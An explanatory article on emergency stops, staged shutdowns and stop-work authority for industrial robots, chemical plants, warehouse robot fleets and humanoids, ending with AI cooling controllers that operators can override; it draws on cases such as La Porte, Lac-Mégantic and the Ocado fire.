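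Making a button well known also risks misuse. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Those escalators normally stopped gradually, over a distance of up to 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), but an emergency stop halted them immediately. A more gradual emergency stop would make pranks less harmful, but the escalator would drag a trapped person further.

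A factory has fewer pranksters than a public escalator does, and it can train everyone who works near a robot. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the stop buttons are as they approach an escalator. A factory can have each new worker press the button during a drill. The worker learns where the button is, how hard to push it and what the robot does next. The drill also tests the circuit.

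### The cost of restarting

Herrmann described another reason for factory workers to hesitate, which is that a restart takes time and money. Someone has to inspect the cell, reset the button, move the arm back to a safe starting position and perhaps scrap the part in the press. ISO's rule that nobody should have to weigh the effects of a stop can keep the stop from creating a new danger, but the factory still loses money from the interrupted production.

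Suppose an emergency stop halts a line for 15 minutes and the line earns 2,400 an hour, so each stop costs 600. If an injury would cost 500,000, then on money alone a worker should press the button whenever the chance of preventing the injury is above about 1 in 800. That means pressing on a weak suspicion and being wrong nearly every time. If a supervisor asks for an explanation after each needless stop, workers learn to wait until they are sure, which is usually too late with a fast robot.

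Managers can make workers more willing to press the emergency stop without changing the safety circuit. They can choose not to count stops against a shift's output, and they can thank people for pressing the button even when there turns out to be no danger. Engineers can make recovery faster, for example by programming the robot to record which part it was holding, as long as a person still checks the cell and deliberately restarts the robot. They can also provide an ordinary pause button for jams and quality problems, so that the emergency stop is not the only way to halt a bad batch.

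### Buttons that show who is in control

A red button shows whether someone has pressed it, but not what the automation is doing or whether it is close to its limits. In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) propose physical controls that both the person and the automation can move. Their simplest example is a light switch that flips itself when a home-automation rule turns on the light. Anyone can see from the switch whether the light is on, and can flip it back.

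They argue that screens have weakened people's control over machines, because a touchscreen often separates where a person acts from where the result appears. One of their examples is the collision of the US warship *John S. McCain*, whose steering and throttle controls were in touchscreen menus. They also blame poor training, so the accident alone doesn't establish that levers are safer than screens.

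Their controls behave in three ways. A control can change its own position, as the light switch does. It can resist or hide when using it would be unsafe. For example, a button that connects a generator to the power grid would become easier to press as the two synchronized. A control can also draw attention to itself. If a chemical plant's readings became unstable but stayed within limits, a cover over the emergency stop would open to show the operator that the system was uncertain.

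The last idea addresses a real weakness, since operators may not realise the automation is in trouble until an alarm sounds. But putting the stop under a cover that the automation controls is risky, because if the sensors miss the danger, the cover stays shut when the operator most needs the button. Even if the operator can lift the cover by hand, lifting it and then pressing the button is arguably two actions, and ISO 13850 requires that one be enough. The standard allows shrouds to prevent accidental presses, but a shroud can do this without covering the button.

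A safer version would leave the button exposed and signal uncertainty with a light or a raised ring around it. An emergency stop should not release itself, because only a person may reset it, and it should not resist or hide, because that would let the automation affect whether people could stop it. Both behaviours could work well on other controls in the cell. For example, a mode switch could turn by itself when the AI planner took over from manual control, so that a worker at the gate could see what was controlling the arm.

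Goedicke and colleagues have built only early prototypes and have not yet shown whether such controls work better than existing ones. A useful test would measure how quickly operators notice that the automation is having problems, and whether they start to assume that an unlit button means all is well. That assumption could cancel any gain in speed, because an operator who waits for the button to light up has stopped watching the robot.

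## Shutting down a chemical plant or refinery

A robot is usually less dangerous once its motors have no power, because the main hazard is its movement. In a chemical plant, the main hazard is the hot, pressurised or reacting material in the vessels and pipes. This material stays dangerous after the machinery stops, and some of the machinery, such as cooling pumps, keeps it under control. An abrupt halt can therefore cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators and automatic systems have to stop the equipment in a set order, which Perez calls a sequenced shutdown.

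Perez describes a railway accident in which cutting power had this effect. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters followed the railway's instructions and shut off its fuel and electrical breakers. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

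### A staged shutdown of one reactor

In a hypothetical plant, two liquids react in a steel tank and give off heat. A stirrer mixes them, and a pump sends cooling water through a jacket around the tank to hold the contents at 80°C. If someone cuts all the power, the feed pumps stop, but the stirrer and the cooling pump stop too. The liquid already in the tank keeps reacting and giving off heat.

As the liquid gets hotter, it reacts faster and gives off more heat. If the temperature rises by 2°C a minute at first and the reaction rate doubles with every 10°C rise, the first 10°C takes about 3.6 minutes, the next 10°C takes 1.8 minutes and the third takes 0.9. Engineers call this a runaway reaction. It ends when the ingredients run out, but the pressure may burst the tank before then.

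A planned shutdown of the same reactor might go like this:

1. Operators close the feed valves so that no more reactive liquid enters.
2. They keep stirring and cooling until the liquid in the tank has finished reacting and has cooled down.
3. They lower the pressure by sending gas to a flare, which burns it, or to a scrubber, which removes the harmful part.
4. They drain the tank and flush it with nitrogen, which does not react with the residue.
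5. They close the valves that connect the reactor to neighbouring equipment.
6. They switch off the stirrer and the cooling pump, and lock the power supply and valves before anyone opens the tank.

Shutting down a chemical plant or refinery can take hours. In an emergency, automatic equipment immediately closes the feed valves and turns the cooling up to maximum, and the later steps can wait.

The power may also fail without anyone cutting it, so engineers choose valves that move to a safe position on their own. In this reactor, one spring closes the feed valve when its power or air supply fails, and another opens the cooling-water valve. A spring can't run the cooling pump, so the pump needs a backup power supply. According to Perez, the dominant practice in the industry is to design safety equipment to trip when it loses power, though IEC 61511, the main international standard for such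 equipment, doesn't require it.

### Five layers of protection

Chemical plants have several layers of protection so that a failure in one does not necessarily cause an accident. In the example reactor, they might work as follows.

| Layer | When it acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal control | All the time | A controller adjusts the cooling water to hold 80°C |
| Alarm and operator response | At 90°C | An operator finds the cause, restores the cooling or stops the feeds |
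| Safety instrumented system | At 100°C | Separate sensors and logic close the feed valves and open the cooling fully |
| Relief valve | At a set pressure | The valve opens and sends gas to the flare or scrubber |
| Containment | After a leak | A wall around the reactor holds the escaped liquid |

Engineers can estimate how well the layers work together by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose the cooling fails once in 10 years. If the operator responds wrongly one time in 10, and the safety instrumented system and the relief valve each fail one time in 100, all three layers fail during the same cooling failure about once in a million years.

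That estimate is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the controller, the alarm and the safety instrumented system all use the same thermometer, and once in ten years it sticks at 80°C. The controller doesn't increase the cooling, the alarm doesn't sound and the safety system doesn't act. Only the relief valve is left, so the reactor bursts about once in 1,000 years, a thousand times as often as in the first estimate.

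This is why the safety instrumented system needs its own sensors, logic and valves. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* requires that protection layers be independent of one another and of whatever started the problem. Refineries must also estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk, using failure data that include human factors. As with the robot's separate stop circuit, the safety system stays just as reliable if an AI controller replaces the ordinary one.

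The California rule also ranks safety measures by effectiveness. Removing the hazard comes first, for example by using a harmless chemical instead of a toxic one. Barriers with no moving parts, such as the wall around the reactor, rank above automatic devices. Procedures that people have to follow come last, and an operator's response to an alarm depends partly on them.

The safety system also needs protection from attackers, because it usually runs on software. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the safety controllers, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. If it had worked as intended, the plant might have kept running normally without its safety layer. The attack is a good reason to restrict who can change the safety program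 and to keep at least one layer that has no software, such as a spring-loaded relief valve.

### Manual trips and bypasses

A manual trip is a button or switch that starts the safety system's shutdown sequence before any reading has crossed its limit. In the example reactor, it closes the feed valves and opens the cooling fully, but leaves the stirrer running. Like a robot's emergency stop, it requires a single action and overrides normal control. Unlike the automatic trip, it lets an operator act on evidence that no sensor measures, such as an unusual noise from a pump.

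A bypass temporarily disables part of the safety system. Plants need bypasses because testing a temperature sensor would otherwise shut down the reactor. But a bypass also lets someone keep a plant running without that protection, so it needs stricter control than a manual trip.

In a sound bypass procedure, the person who wants the bypass states in writing which function it disables, why and for how long. Someone who understands the hazard approves it, preferably someone not responsible for production that day. Operators take a substitute precaution, such as watching a second thermometer. The control room displays the bypass, and each shift tells the next about it. Finally, a technician removes the bypass, and a second person tests the function and signs the log.

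The final check is easy to skip because the plant runs just as well without it. In spring 2014, workers at DuPont's insecticide unit in La Porte, Texas, wanted to rinse a chemical tank with water during maintenance. An interlock, an automatic safety function, would have closed the water valve, so they connected an air line directly to the valve to hold it open. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) found that nobody removed this bypass when the maintenance ended. The plant's interlock programme did not require anyone to check that bypassed interlocks were working again before production resumed.

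### La Porte, November 2014

The bypass at La Porte helped set off the events that led to the toxic gas release. In November, someone opened a second valve by mistake, and water flowed into the tank and diluted a raw material. This forced the insecticide unit to shut down on 10 November. During the shutdown, water also got into a pipe that carried methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical. The two formed an ice-like plug in the cold weather.

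The plug prevented a restart, and workers spent days trying to clear it. They ran hot water over the pipe and opened valves to a waste-gas pipe so that the methyl mercaptan could escape as it expanded. In the 17 hours before the accident, small releases set off 32 gas alarms. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that staff associated these alarms with the repair work and had come to see both the alarms and the smell as normal.

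Early on 15 November the plug melted, and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into the waste-gas pipe. High-pressure alarms began at 2:51 am. Staff thought the cause was condensate, which they believed was mostly water. It often collected in that pipe and raised the pressure, and they had fixed this many times by draining the pipe by hand. A worker, probably the shift supervisor, opened the drain valves, and methyl mercaptan poured out and killed the supervisor.

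Three gas detectors in the building triggered alarms between 3:24 and 3:26 am. The control-room operator acknowledged them but later did not remember doing so, because he had been trying to bring the pressure down. Control-room staff took about 40 minutes to realise how serious the release was. Three more workers died, two of them after going in to rescue colleagues.

The staff's first explanation was reasonable, since draining the pipe had worked before, but the plant's warnings gave them little reason to reconsider. The gas alarms went off at 25 parts per million, although the legal exposure limit was 10, and they appeared only on a control-room screen. The building had no automatic sirens or lights to warn people at the door. Workers could smell methyl mercaptan at a five-thousandth of the legal limit, so they could not judge from the smell whether a leak was dangerous.

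An automatic shut-off linked to the gas detectors would have tripped without anyone having to interpret the alarms. But with 32 gas alarms in 17 hours, it would probably have tripped repeatedly, and workers might well have bypassed it. The plant first had to fix the leaks and the waste-gas pipe so that alarms would be rare enough to be taken seriously.

The La Porte accident also shows that a stopped plant is not necessarily safe. The unit had been out of production for days, but a pump on the methyl mercaptan tank had been running since the last attempt to restart the unit. The pump produced a higher pressure than some nearby relief valves could hold. Those valves were designed to release nitrogen, but they probably released the toxic liquid into the open air as well.

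Staff could have slowed the release much sooner. They turned off the pump at 6:02 am, about three hours after the release began, and closed the tank's emergency isolation valve at 10:07, seven hours after it began. The Chemical Safety Board found that they might have located the source earlier by using data on the falling level in the tank. But the supervisor who should have advised the emergency team was dead, and the team had asked the control-room operator to draw maps of the building for the search.

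The staff at La Porte had alarms to interpret, but Perez cites a 2004 explosion in Glasgow where gas from a corroded underground pipe leaked into a basement that had no gas detector.

### Who may order a shutdown

The law lets fewer people shut down a chemical process than press the emergency stop on a robot, because a badly timed or incomplete shutdown can be dangerous. US federal workplace rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". In California's refineries, these are people who have shown in training that they can perform all their assigned duties safely. The refinery must also write down when an emergency shutdown is necessary and who does what.

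Other workers have a narrower right under federal workplace law. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court recognised a right to refuse work that an employee reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. This protects a maintenance worker who smells gas and refuses to keep working, but the worker can't use the right to make anyone close a valve or shut down the process.

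California tried to narrow this gap after the 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. The United Steelworkers union says the fire endangered 19 workers and led 15,000 residents to seek medical attention. The state adopted a new refinery rule in 2017, and a bill analysis, the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026), sets out the three stop-work powers in it:

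- Any employee may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee may recommend to the operator in charge that a unit shut down partly or completely because of a safety hazard.
- The qualified operator in charge may order that shutdown.

Contractors' employees also have the first two powers. The split is sensible because the person who notices a leak may not know which valve to close first, while the operator knows the sequence but may be looking at a screen far from the leak. Its weakness is that it relies entirely on the operator's judgement. At La Porte, the operator was concentrating on the wrong problem, and a recommendation would have helped only if it had changed his mind.

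The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar rule for facilities where a chemical accident could be catastrophic. EPA's *Employee participation* requires that the qualified operator in charge of a unit have the authority to shut it down when a catastrophic release is possible. Employees may also report unaddressed hazards to the company or to EPA, anonymously if they wish. In February, EPA (2026) proposed changes to its rules on employee participation, power loss and many other subjects, partly to remove duplicate requirements.

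California's rule is also under revision. The Western States Petroleum Association, an industry group, sued over it in 2019, and a 2024 settlement committed the state to propose amendments. The California Department of Industrial Relations describes them as clarifications that will make compliance easier. The union says they would severely weaken the rule. According to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, the settlement deals with definitions, the analysis of hazard controls and how employees take part in safety work. The three stop-work powers are not on that list, but a bill before the committee in April 2026 would write them into statute to protect them from later changes. As of July 2026, the department had not set a date for the amendments to take effect.

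Public authorities can also stop a plant, though usually not fast enough to stop a leak. Perez explains that a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. The order can't keep out the people needed to shut the plant down safely. The EPA can issue its own order for up to 60 days when a lawsuit is impracticable. European Union law goes further and requires member states to prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

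### Whether workers use their authority

It is much less clear how often workers use these powers. The Senate committee's analysis gives no figures for California, although the bill would require refineries to document every recommendation to shut down and every shutdown. Comparing these records would show how often operators follow the recommendations. Inspectors would also need to compare the counts with each refinery's leaks and alarms, because a low count would not prove that a refinery is safe.

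Judging by aviation, a written right to stop a refinery unit probably does not ensure that workers will use it. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that pilots abort only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, even though the rules require them to abort and they have the training, the authority and a personal interest in landing safely. A refinery operator often has less clear evidence than a pilot whose instruments show that the approach is outside its limits.

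Money may be one reason workers hesitate to stop a process. The Chemical Safety Board found that DuPont's bonus scheme at La Porte may have discouraged workers from reporting injuries, incidents and near misses. Reporting is different from stopping a process, but a worker who expects to lose a bonus for reporting an accident would probably also hesitate to halt production.

Fear of losing their jobs probably also deters workers, and the law only partly removes that fear. California employers may not fire someone for refusing work that violates safety standards and creates a real and apparent hazard. A worker who is fired anyway can sue for lost wages, but goes without them in the meantime. The 2017 rule also lets refinery workers report hazards anonymously and requires the employer to answer written reports within 30 days. This process can help with a corroding pipe, but it is too slow for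 a leak that needs action within minutes.

Workers may also hesitate because a shutdown has risks of its own. But a weak suspicion can still justify one, as with the robot's emergency stop. Suppose shutting a unit down and restarting it carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious release. If continuing to run it carries a 1 in 100 chance of an equally serious release, the shutdown is justified unless a quick check can show whether the danger is real. Few people would find it natural to shut down a unit over a 1 in 100 chance, particularly after 32 alarms that came to nothing.

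## Stopping mobile and walking robots in a warehouse

Unlike a robot arm or a reactor, warehouse robots move around, often on the same floor as people, so a worker who sees one heading for a colleague may be far from its stop button. Once the robot stops, it may also be in the way.

In a hypothetical warehouse, 200 low, wheeled robots carry pallets at up to 2 metres per second. A central program, the fleet manager, gives them jobs and plans their routes. Each robot has an emergency stop button on its body that, like the button on a robot cell, works through a separate safety controller. The button helps someone standing next to the robot, or pinned against a rack by it, but not someone 20 metres away.

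### Zones, fleets and radio signals

A zone stop halts all the robots in one part of the floor. In a well-designed system, a worker requests access at a gate, the robots inside leave or halt, and the gate unlocks. The worker takes a key from the gate, and the zone can't restart until the key is returned. A fleet stop halts all 200 robots, for example after a faulty update makes them ignore one-way aisles.

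A wireless pendant is a handheld unit with a stop button that lets a supervisor stop one robot or a group from a distance. It can't break an electrical circuit as a wired button does, so it sends a short coded message several times a second until someone presses the button. Under the loss-of-signal rule, the robot brakes when the messages stop, so it also brakes if the pendant's battery runs out or the supervisor walks out of range.

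The rule requires choosing how long the robot waits for a missing message. A robot that waits half a second travels another metre at full speed before it brakes, but one that waits much less stops at every burst of radio interference. A pendant with a flat battery also looks like a working one, so someone might press a dead button in an emergency. The buttons on the robots are therefore still necessary.

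A robot that loses contact with the fleet manager can finish the short stretch of aisle reserved for it and then wait, because its own sensors still protect people. But if it loses the link that carries the emergency stop, it should brake at once.

The main international standard for these machines is ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks. BSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023* (2023) lists the June 2023 edition as current. The standard covers most wheeled warehouse robots, but not vehicles steered only by rails or guides. According to a summary by ANSI, the American national standards body, the brakes must act when the power supply fails or when the truck loses control of its speed or steering.

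A robot's maker can't provide all of these protections, because gates and zones depend on the building. The US standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, therefore has separate parts for the robot and the fleet. ANSI lists a third part, issued in 2026, on the duties of the company that uses the robots.

### A software pause and a safety-rated stop

A supervisor can also pause the robots from a screen. The fleet manager sends the command over the ordinary wireless network, and the navigation software on each robot carries it out. This is good enough for keeping an aisle clear during a delivery, but it does nothing if the navigation software has frozen.

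A safety-rated stop works through the separate safety controller instead, and engineers must show that the whole chain from sensor to brake meets a specified performance level. The two kinds of stop can look identical to the person pressing the button. A buyer can tell them apart by asking whether the stop would still work if the navigation computer crashed.

TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) compares the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 with the older European standard, which required a truck's person-detection system only to generate a signal that enabled the brakes to stop it. The 2020 edition required the truck to stop before its rigid parts touched a stationary person. It also set minimum performance levels for 27 safety functions, including level d for both person detection and brake control.

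The 2023 edition also defines an "operational stop", which the final draft from ISO (2023) treats separately from normal and emergency stops. Under European machinery law, an operational stop may leave the motors powered, but something must monitor that the machine stays still. An ordinary pause command does not include that monitoring.

Amazon combines software with other protections in its warehouses. Robots there carry storage shelves across a floor that people normally stay off, but when an item falls from a shelf, someone has to fetch it. Built In's *Safety wearable helps robots steer clear of Amazon warehouse workers* describes the older method, in which workers marked the squares of floor where they would be working and the traffic planner routed robots around them. This method protected only the marked squares, so a worker who followed a rolling tin into an unmarked square was no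 longer protected.

Amazon later introduced a vest that signals its wearer's location. One worker told Amazon that he is among 25 to 30 people on his shift who wear it. He activates an access path before walking out, and the robots slow down or take another route. Any robot that gets too close to him stops. This protection moves with the wearer but doesn't cover a colleague who runs in to help without a vest. Amazon also uses training, physical barriers and systems on board the robots.

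### Why the scanner has to act first

The distance a robot travels before it stops is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the time before the brakes act and a is the braking rate. If a person takes 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press a button, a robot at 2 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time. If the brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, it needs another 2 metres, for a total of 5. Stronger brakes would shorten only the second part, and they might throw the load off.

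A laser scanner on the robot might trigger a protective stop in a tenth of a second. The table compares the two at several speeds, with the same braking rate.

| Speed (m/s) | Person reacts in 1.5 s | Scanner reacts in 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 m | 0.08 m |
| 1 | 2 m | 0.6 m |
| 2 | 5 m | 2.2 m |
| 4 | 14 m | 8.4 m |

IFSEC Global reports the highest speed, for the robots of the British online grocer Ocado, which run on top of a storage grid, away from people. If a robot is moving at 2 metres per second, a person with a pendant would have to see the collision coming while the robot was still 5 metres away, and would have to be watching that robot out of 200. The pendant is better for problems the scanner can't detect, such as a load that has started to lean.

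The scanner's advantage depends on the floor. If spilled oil halves the braking rate, the robot travelling at 2 metres per second needs 4.2 metres to stop instead of 2.2. ANSI requires the brakes to stop the truck within the range of its person-detection system, so an engineer has to set that range for the worst floor the robot will cross.

Even a perfect scanner can't prevent every collision. If someone steps out from between two racks 1 metre ahead of the robot while it is travelling at 2 metres per second, it will still be moving at about 1.5 metres per second when it reaches them. It could stop in time only if it were travelling at no more than about 1.3 metres per second. TÜV Rheinland notes that the 2020 standard doesn't cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. The warehouse has to address that danger itself, for example by making robots slow down near the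 ends of aisles.

Robots sometimes have to drive so close to a conveyor or wall that the scanner would always stop them. The 2020 edition lets a truck mute its person detection in some such places. In one of the cases TÜV Rheinland lists, where there is at least half a metre of clearance, the truck can travel at up to 0.3 metres per second, and the floor needs markings or extra warnings.

Many robots also have a bumper. SAFELOG (2024), which makes these vehicles, says its bumpers now mainly protect the electronics and back up the safety sensors. The bumpers sit 30 millimetres above the floor so that the vehicle can't run over a foot in a safety shoe.

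### The cost of stopping everything

Stopping a fleet of 200 robots leaves each one wherever it is. Some block aisles, and one may have a pallet half on a conveyor. Mondaq's *4 Risks Supply Chain Leaders Can't Ignore With Humanoid Robots* points out that when a robot in a critical workflow goes down, later tasks pause, unfinished work piles up and supervisors have to reassign people.

Recovery can also be more dangerous than normal operation, because people enter areas that robots usually have to themselves. In *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, Posch (2026) recounts a death at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 1979. The automated inventory system had a problem, so a worker went into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. Production had slowed, but a transfer vehicle was still live, and it killed him. A keyed zone stop would have let him keep the vehicle off while he was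 inside.

Restarting a fleet takes planning too. If two workers split the 200 robots between them and spend 30 seconds checking each one, the inspection alone takes 50 minutes. They then have to confirm that everyone has left and release the robots in an order that doesn't create new jams. Robots at junctions and exits should usually go first because they block the ones behind them. The fleet manager also needs a record of which pallets people moved by hand, or it may send a robot to collect one that is no longer there.

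These drawbacks are a good reason to provide stops that each cover only some of the robots. Workers will probably use these sooner, but as with a row of robot cells, they have to know which robots each stop covers. Someone who has to look up a zone number while a robot approaches would be better off with a single button that stops every robot.

In a fire, stopping every robot immediately may be the wrong response, because one could stop under a fire door and hold it open. Grenzebach's *Fire safety is an indispensable part of intralogistics* describes a module that moves the company's vehicles out of restricted areas as soon as the alarm sounds. Because the robots keep moving for a short time, they still need working scanners, and firefighters need a way to halt them afterwards.

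### The fire at Ocado's warehouse in Andover

Firefighters faced this problem in February 2019, when a fire destroyed Ocado's automated warehouse in Andover, England. Robots collected groceries from two storage grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) explains that the designers had not intended people to enter the grids.

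At 1:41 am an electrical arc set a robot on fire while it was charging. The air-sampling fire detector didn't detect the fire as intended, and an engineer saw it only at 2:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff switched them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly in that time. Staff called the fire service about an hour after ignition.

It is unclear whether the robots had stopped. Coresight Research (2019) reports that an unnamed firefighter told *The Times* that crews had to dodge moving robots, while Ocado said the system would have cut the robots' power once the fire alarm went off. Both accounts could be partly true, since a cut-off triggered by an alarm comes late if the detector misses the fire. The robots ran on batteries, so turning off the building's electricity would not have stopped them directly. They also received data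 over a private wireless network, so it matters what each robot does when that network fails.

It is more certain that firefighters had trouble reaching the fire. A union official told *The Times* that they couldn't see through the smoke and risked falling into deep gaps in the grid. According to Insurance Journal (2019), they had to cut holes in the roof to reach the blaze. They couldn't have entered the grid even if every robot had stopped.

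A fleet stop also wouldn't have put out the burning robot. The person overseeing the system needed to cut the charging current, call for help and leave the sprinklers on. Staff had the power to turn the sprinklers off, and they used it at the wrong moment. In a second report, *Presentation* (2019), Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority concluded that the late call and the sprinkler shutdown contributed to the fire's growth, and that by then the crews could not have saved the building.

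BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reported that Ocado later added local smoke detectors and heat sensors and removed the robots' plastic lids, which had caught fire. These changes are probably more useful than another stop button, because they make a fire less likely and give staff more time to respond.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power leaves a wheeled pallet robot standing still, but it can make a two-legged robot fall, because that robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and that a safety engineer warned that one could crush a person as it fell. Humanoid makers say they know of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids, but companies have only begun to put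 them in workplaces.

If a robot can fall, the safe distance from it depends on its height as well as its stopping distance. A robot 1.8 metres tall can hit someone up to roughly that far away when it topples. Moving at 1 metre per second with a fast scanner, it needs 0.6 metres to stop, so people would have to be about 2.4 metres away to be clear of a fall.

StandICT.eu's *ISO 13850:2015* lists an exception for machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, but this is not a blanket exemption for humanoids. Stopping a humanoid's arms could save someone it is pressing against a shelf, while cutting its power could make it fall on and kill someone kneeling in front of it. Designers therefore have to change what the robot does after someone presses the button.

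The obvious approach is a controlled stop, in which power stays on until the robot is in a stable position. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility Robotics' latest humanoid, which drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Despite the title, this is a sensible safety measure, since a kneeling robot has a shorter distance to fall and the response begins before anyone has to press a button.

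Neura Robotics uses a different method for its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1. The company's founder told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and collapses onto itself if it can't. If this works as he describes, folding straight down keeps the robot from falling on people nearby.

A walking robot takes time to kneel and needs working joints, a working controller and power to do it. A fault in any of these may be the reason for the stop. A robot that kneels while its hand is caught in someone's sleeve would pull that person down. The design therefore needs a fallback that works without power, such as joints with enough mechanical resistance to make the robot sink slowly. Until makers can show that such designs work, distance and barriers are safer. Mint reports that Agility's robots at one car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage.

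ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced. According to the ISO proposal, the standard is needed because ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial workplaces. As of June 2026, ISO listed the new standard as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. A second part will deal with how companies integrate these robots into a workplace.

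Carole Franklin, who leads standards development at the US trade group A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aimed to publish it around May 2028. Warehouses will therefore probably use humanoids for some time before the international standard for stopping them is finished.

Engineers also need to agree on how to test a fall. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that a group of more than 60 people called for measurable stability criteria and work on how robots respond when they fall. Shared tests would let a buyer compare a robot that kneels with one that collapses. A video of a successful stop doesn't show how often the method fails, or what happens when the robot is carrying a heavy box on a ramp.

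### Keeping AI out of the safety function

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues that AI may plan the robots' routes but must not be responsible for safety. On this view, a learned model can choose the fastest aisle, while a simpler, separate system stops the robot if anyone is in the way, so a bad choice by the model loses time but doesn't hurt anyone.

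The argument is strong partly because it is hard to show that a learned model is reliable enough. Engineers can use known failure rates and the circuit design to calculate whether a stop built from ordinary parts meets level d, but they have no comparable calculation for a model that detects people in camera images. If they relied on testing alone, they would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the model has less than one per million hours. The hypothetical fleet of 200 robots would have to run continuously for more than 20 months to reach that total, and an update to the model could make the result out of date.

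The case for AI in the safety function is that simple scanners miss things and stop robots too often. A scanner near the floor may miss a forklift's raised forks, and it can't distinguish a person from a sheet of loose packaging. Needless stops cost money and tempt people to disable the scanner. Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data and stops the robot only when conditions are unsafe. Nvidia's robotics director told Mint that the safety system and the system doing the work need to exchange information often.

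Letting AI cancel stops is riskier than letting it add them. An AI system that can cancel the scanner's stops can make a robot hit someone the scanner has already detected, while one that can only add stops might annoy people but can't cause that kind of collision. Allowing AI only to add stops would capture some of the benefit, such as braking for raised forks, but the robots would still stop for loose packaging.

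Certification of more advanced detection has already begun. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its fast robot arm, which works without a fence, was safety certified, with all its safety functions at level d. These include a system that detects nearby objects and adjusts the arm's speed. The company markets the arm as "Physical AI", but that doesn't necessarily mean a learned model makes the safety decision. The arm is also fixed in place, so unlike a mobile robot, it doesn't have to handle new aisles and changing floors.

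Humanoids make it harder to keep the safety controller separate from the AI. A wheeled robot's safety controller can apply the brakes regardless of the AI planner's commands, but a humanoid's has to keep the robot balanced while it kneels. If the balance software is a learned model, the stop depends on AI. Engineers could limit that dependence by giving the robot a separate, simpler program for kneeling, but the program would have to work from any position the AI might leave the robot in.

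## AI controllers that plant operators can switch off

An AI controller is a learned model that sets process values such as temperatures and flows. Switching it off usually leaves the machinery running. A building's cooling system, for example, can usually return to the simpler rules it ran on before anyone added AI, whereas a walking robot may need its AI in order to stop safely. An operator who switches off the controller rejects all of its decisions at once and doesn't have to work out a better plan.

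### Google's data-centre cooling

Data centres are buildings full of servers, which turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, which operators checked and carried out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned usepractices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether Google could get similar energy savings without the manual work.

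By August 2018 the AI was setting the controls itself in several data centres. It repeats this cycle every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud collects a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect temperature and energy use.
3. The AI discards actions that break a safety constraint or that it has little confidence in, and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest.
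4. The cloud software checks that choice against a list of constraints defined by the data-centre operators.
5. The local control system in the data centre checks it against its own constraints, and only then carries it out.

Suppose the AI sends an instruction to run two of five pumps on a mild night. If the local controller requires at least three, it blocks the instruction, even if an outdated limit in the cloud allows two.

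Operators now set the boundaries in advance and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each set of pump and temperature settings. A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day, and few people could check that many carefully.

### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that keep the system within its limits.

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety constraints |
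| Automatic failover | Moves the system to a neutral state if the AI violates a constraint |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again on site |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the equipment |
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions in which the AI has low confidence |
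| Backup rules | Run the cooling when the AI is off |
| Human override | Outranks any action by the AI and is always available |

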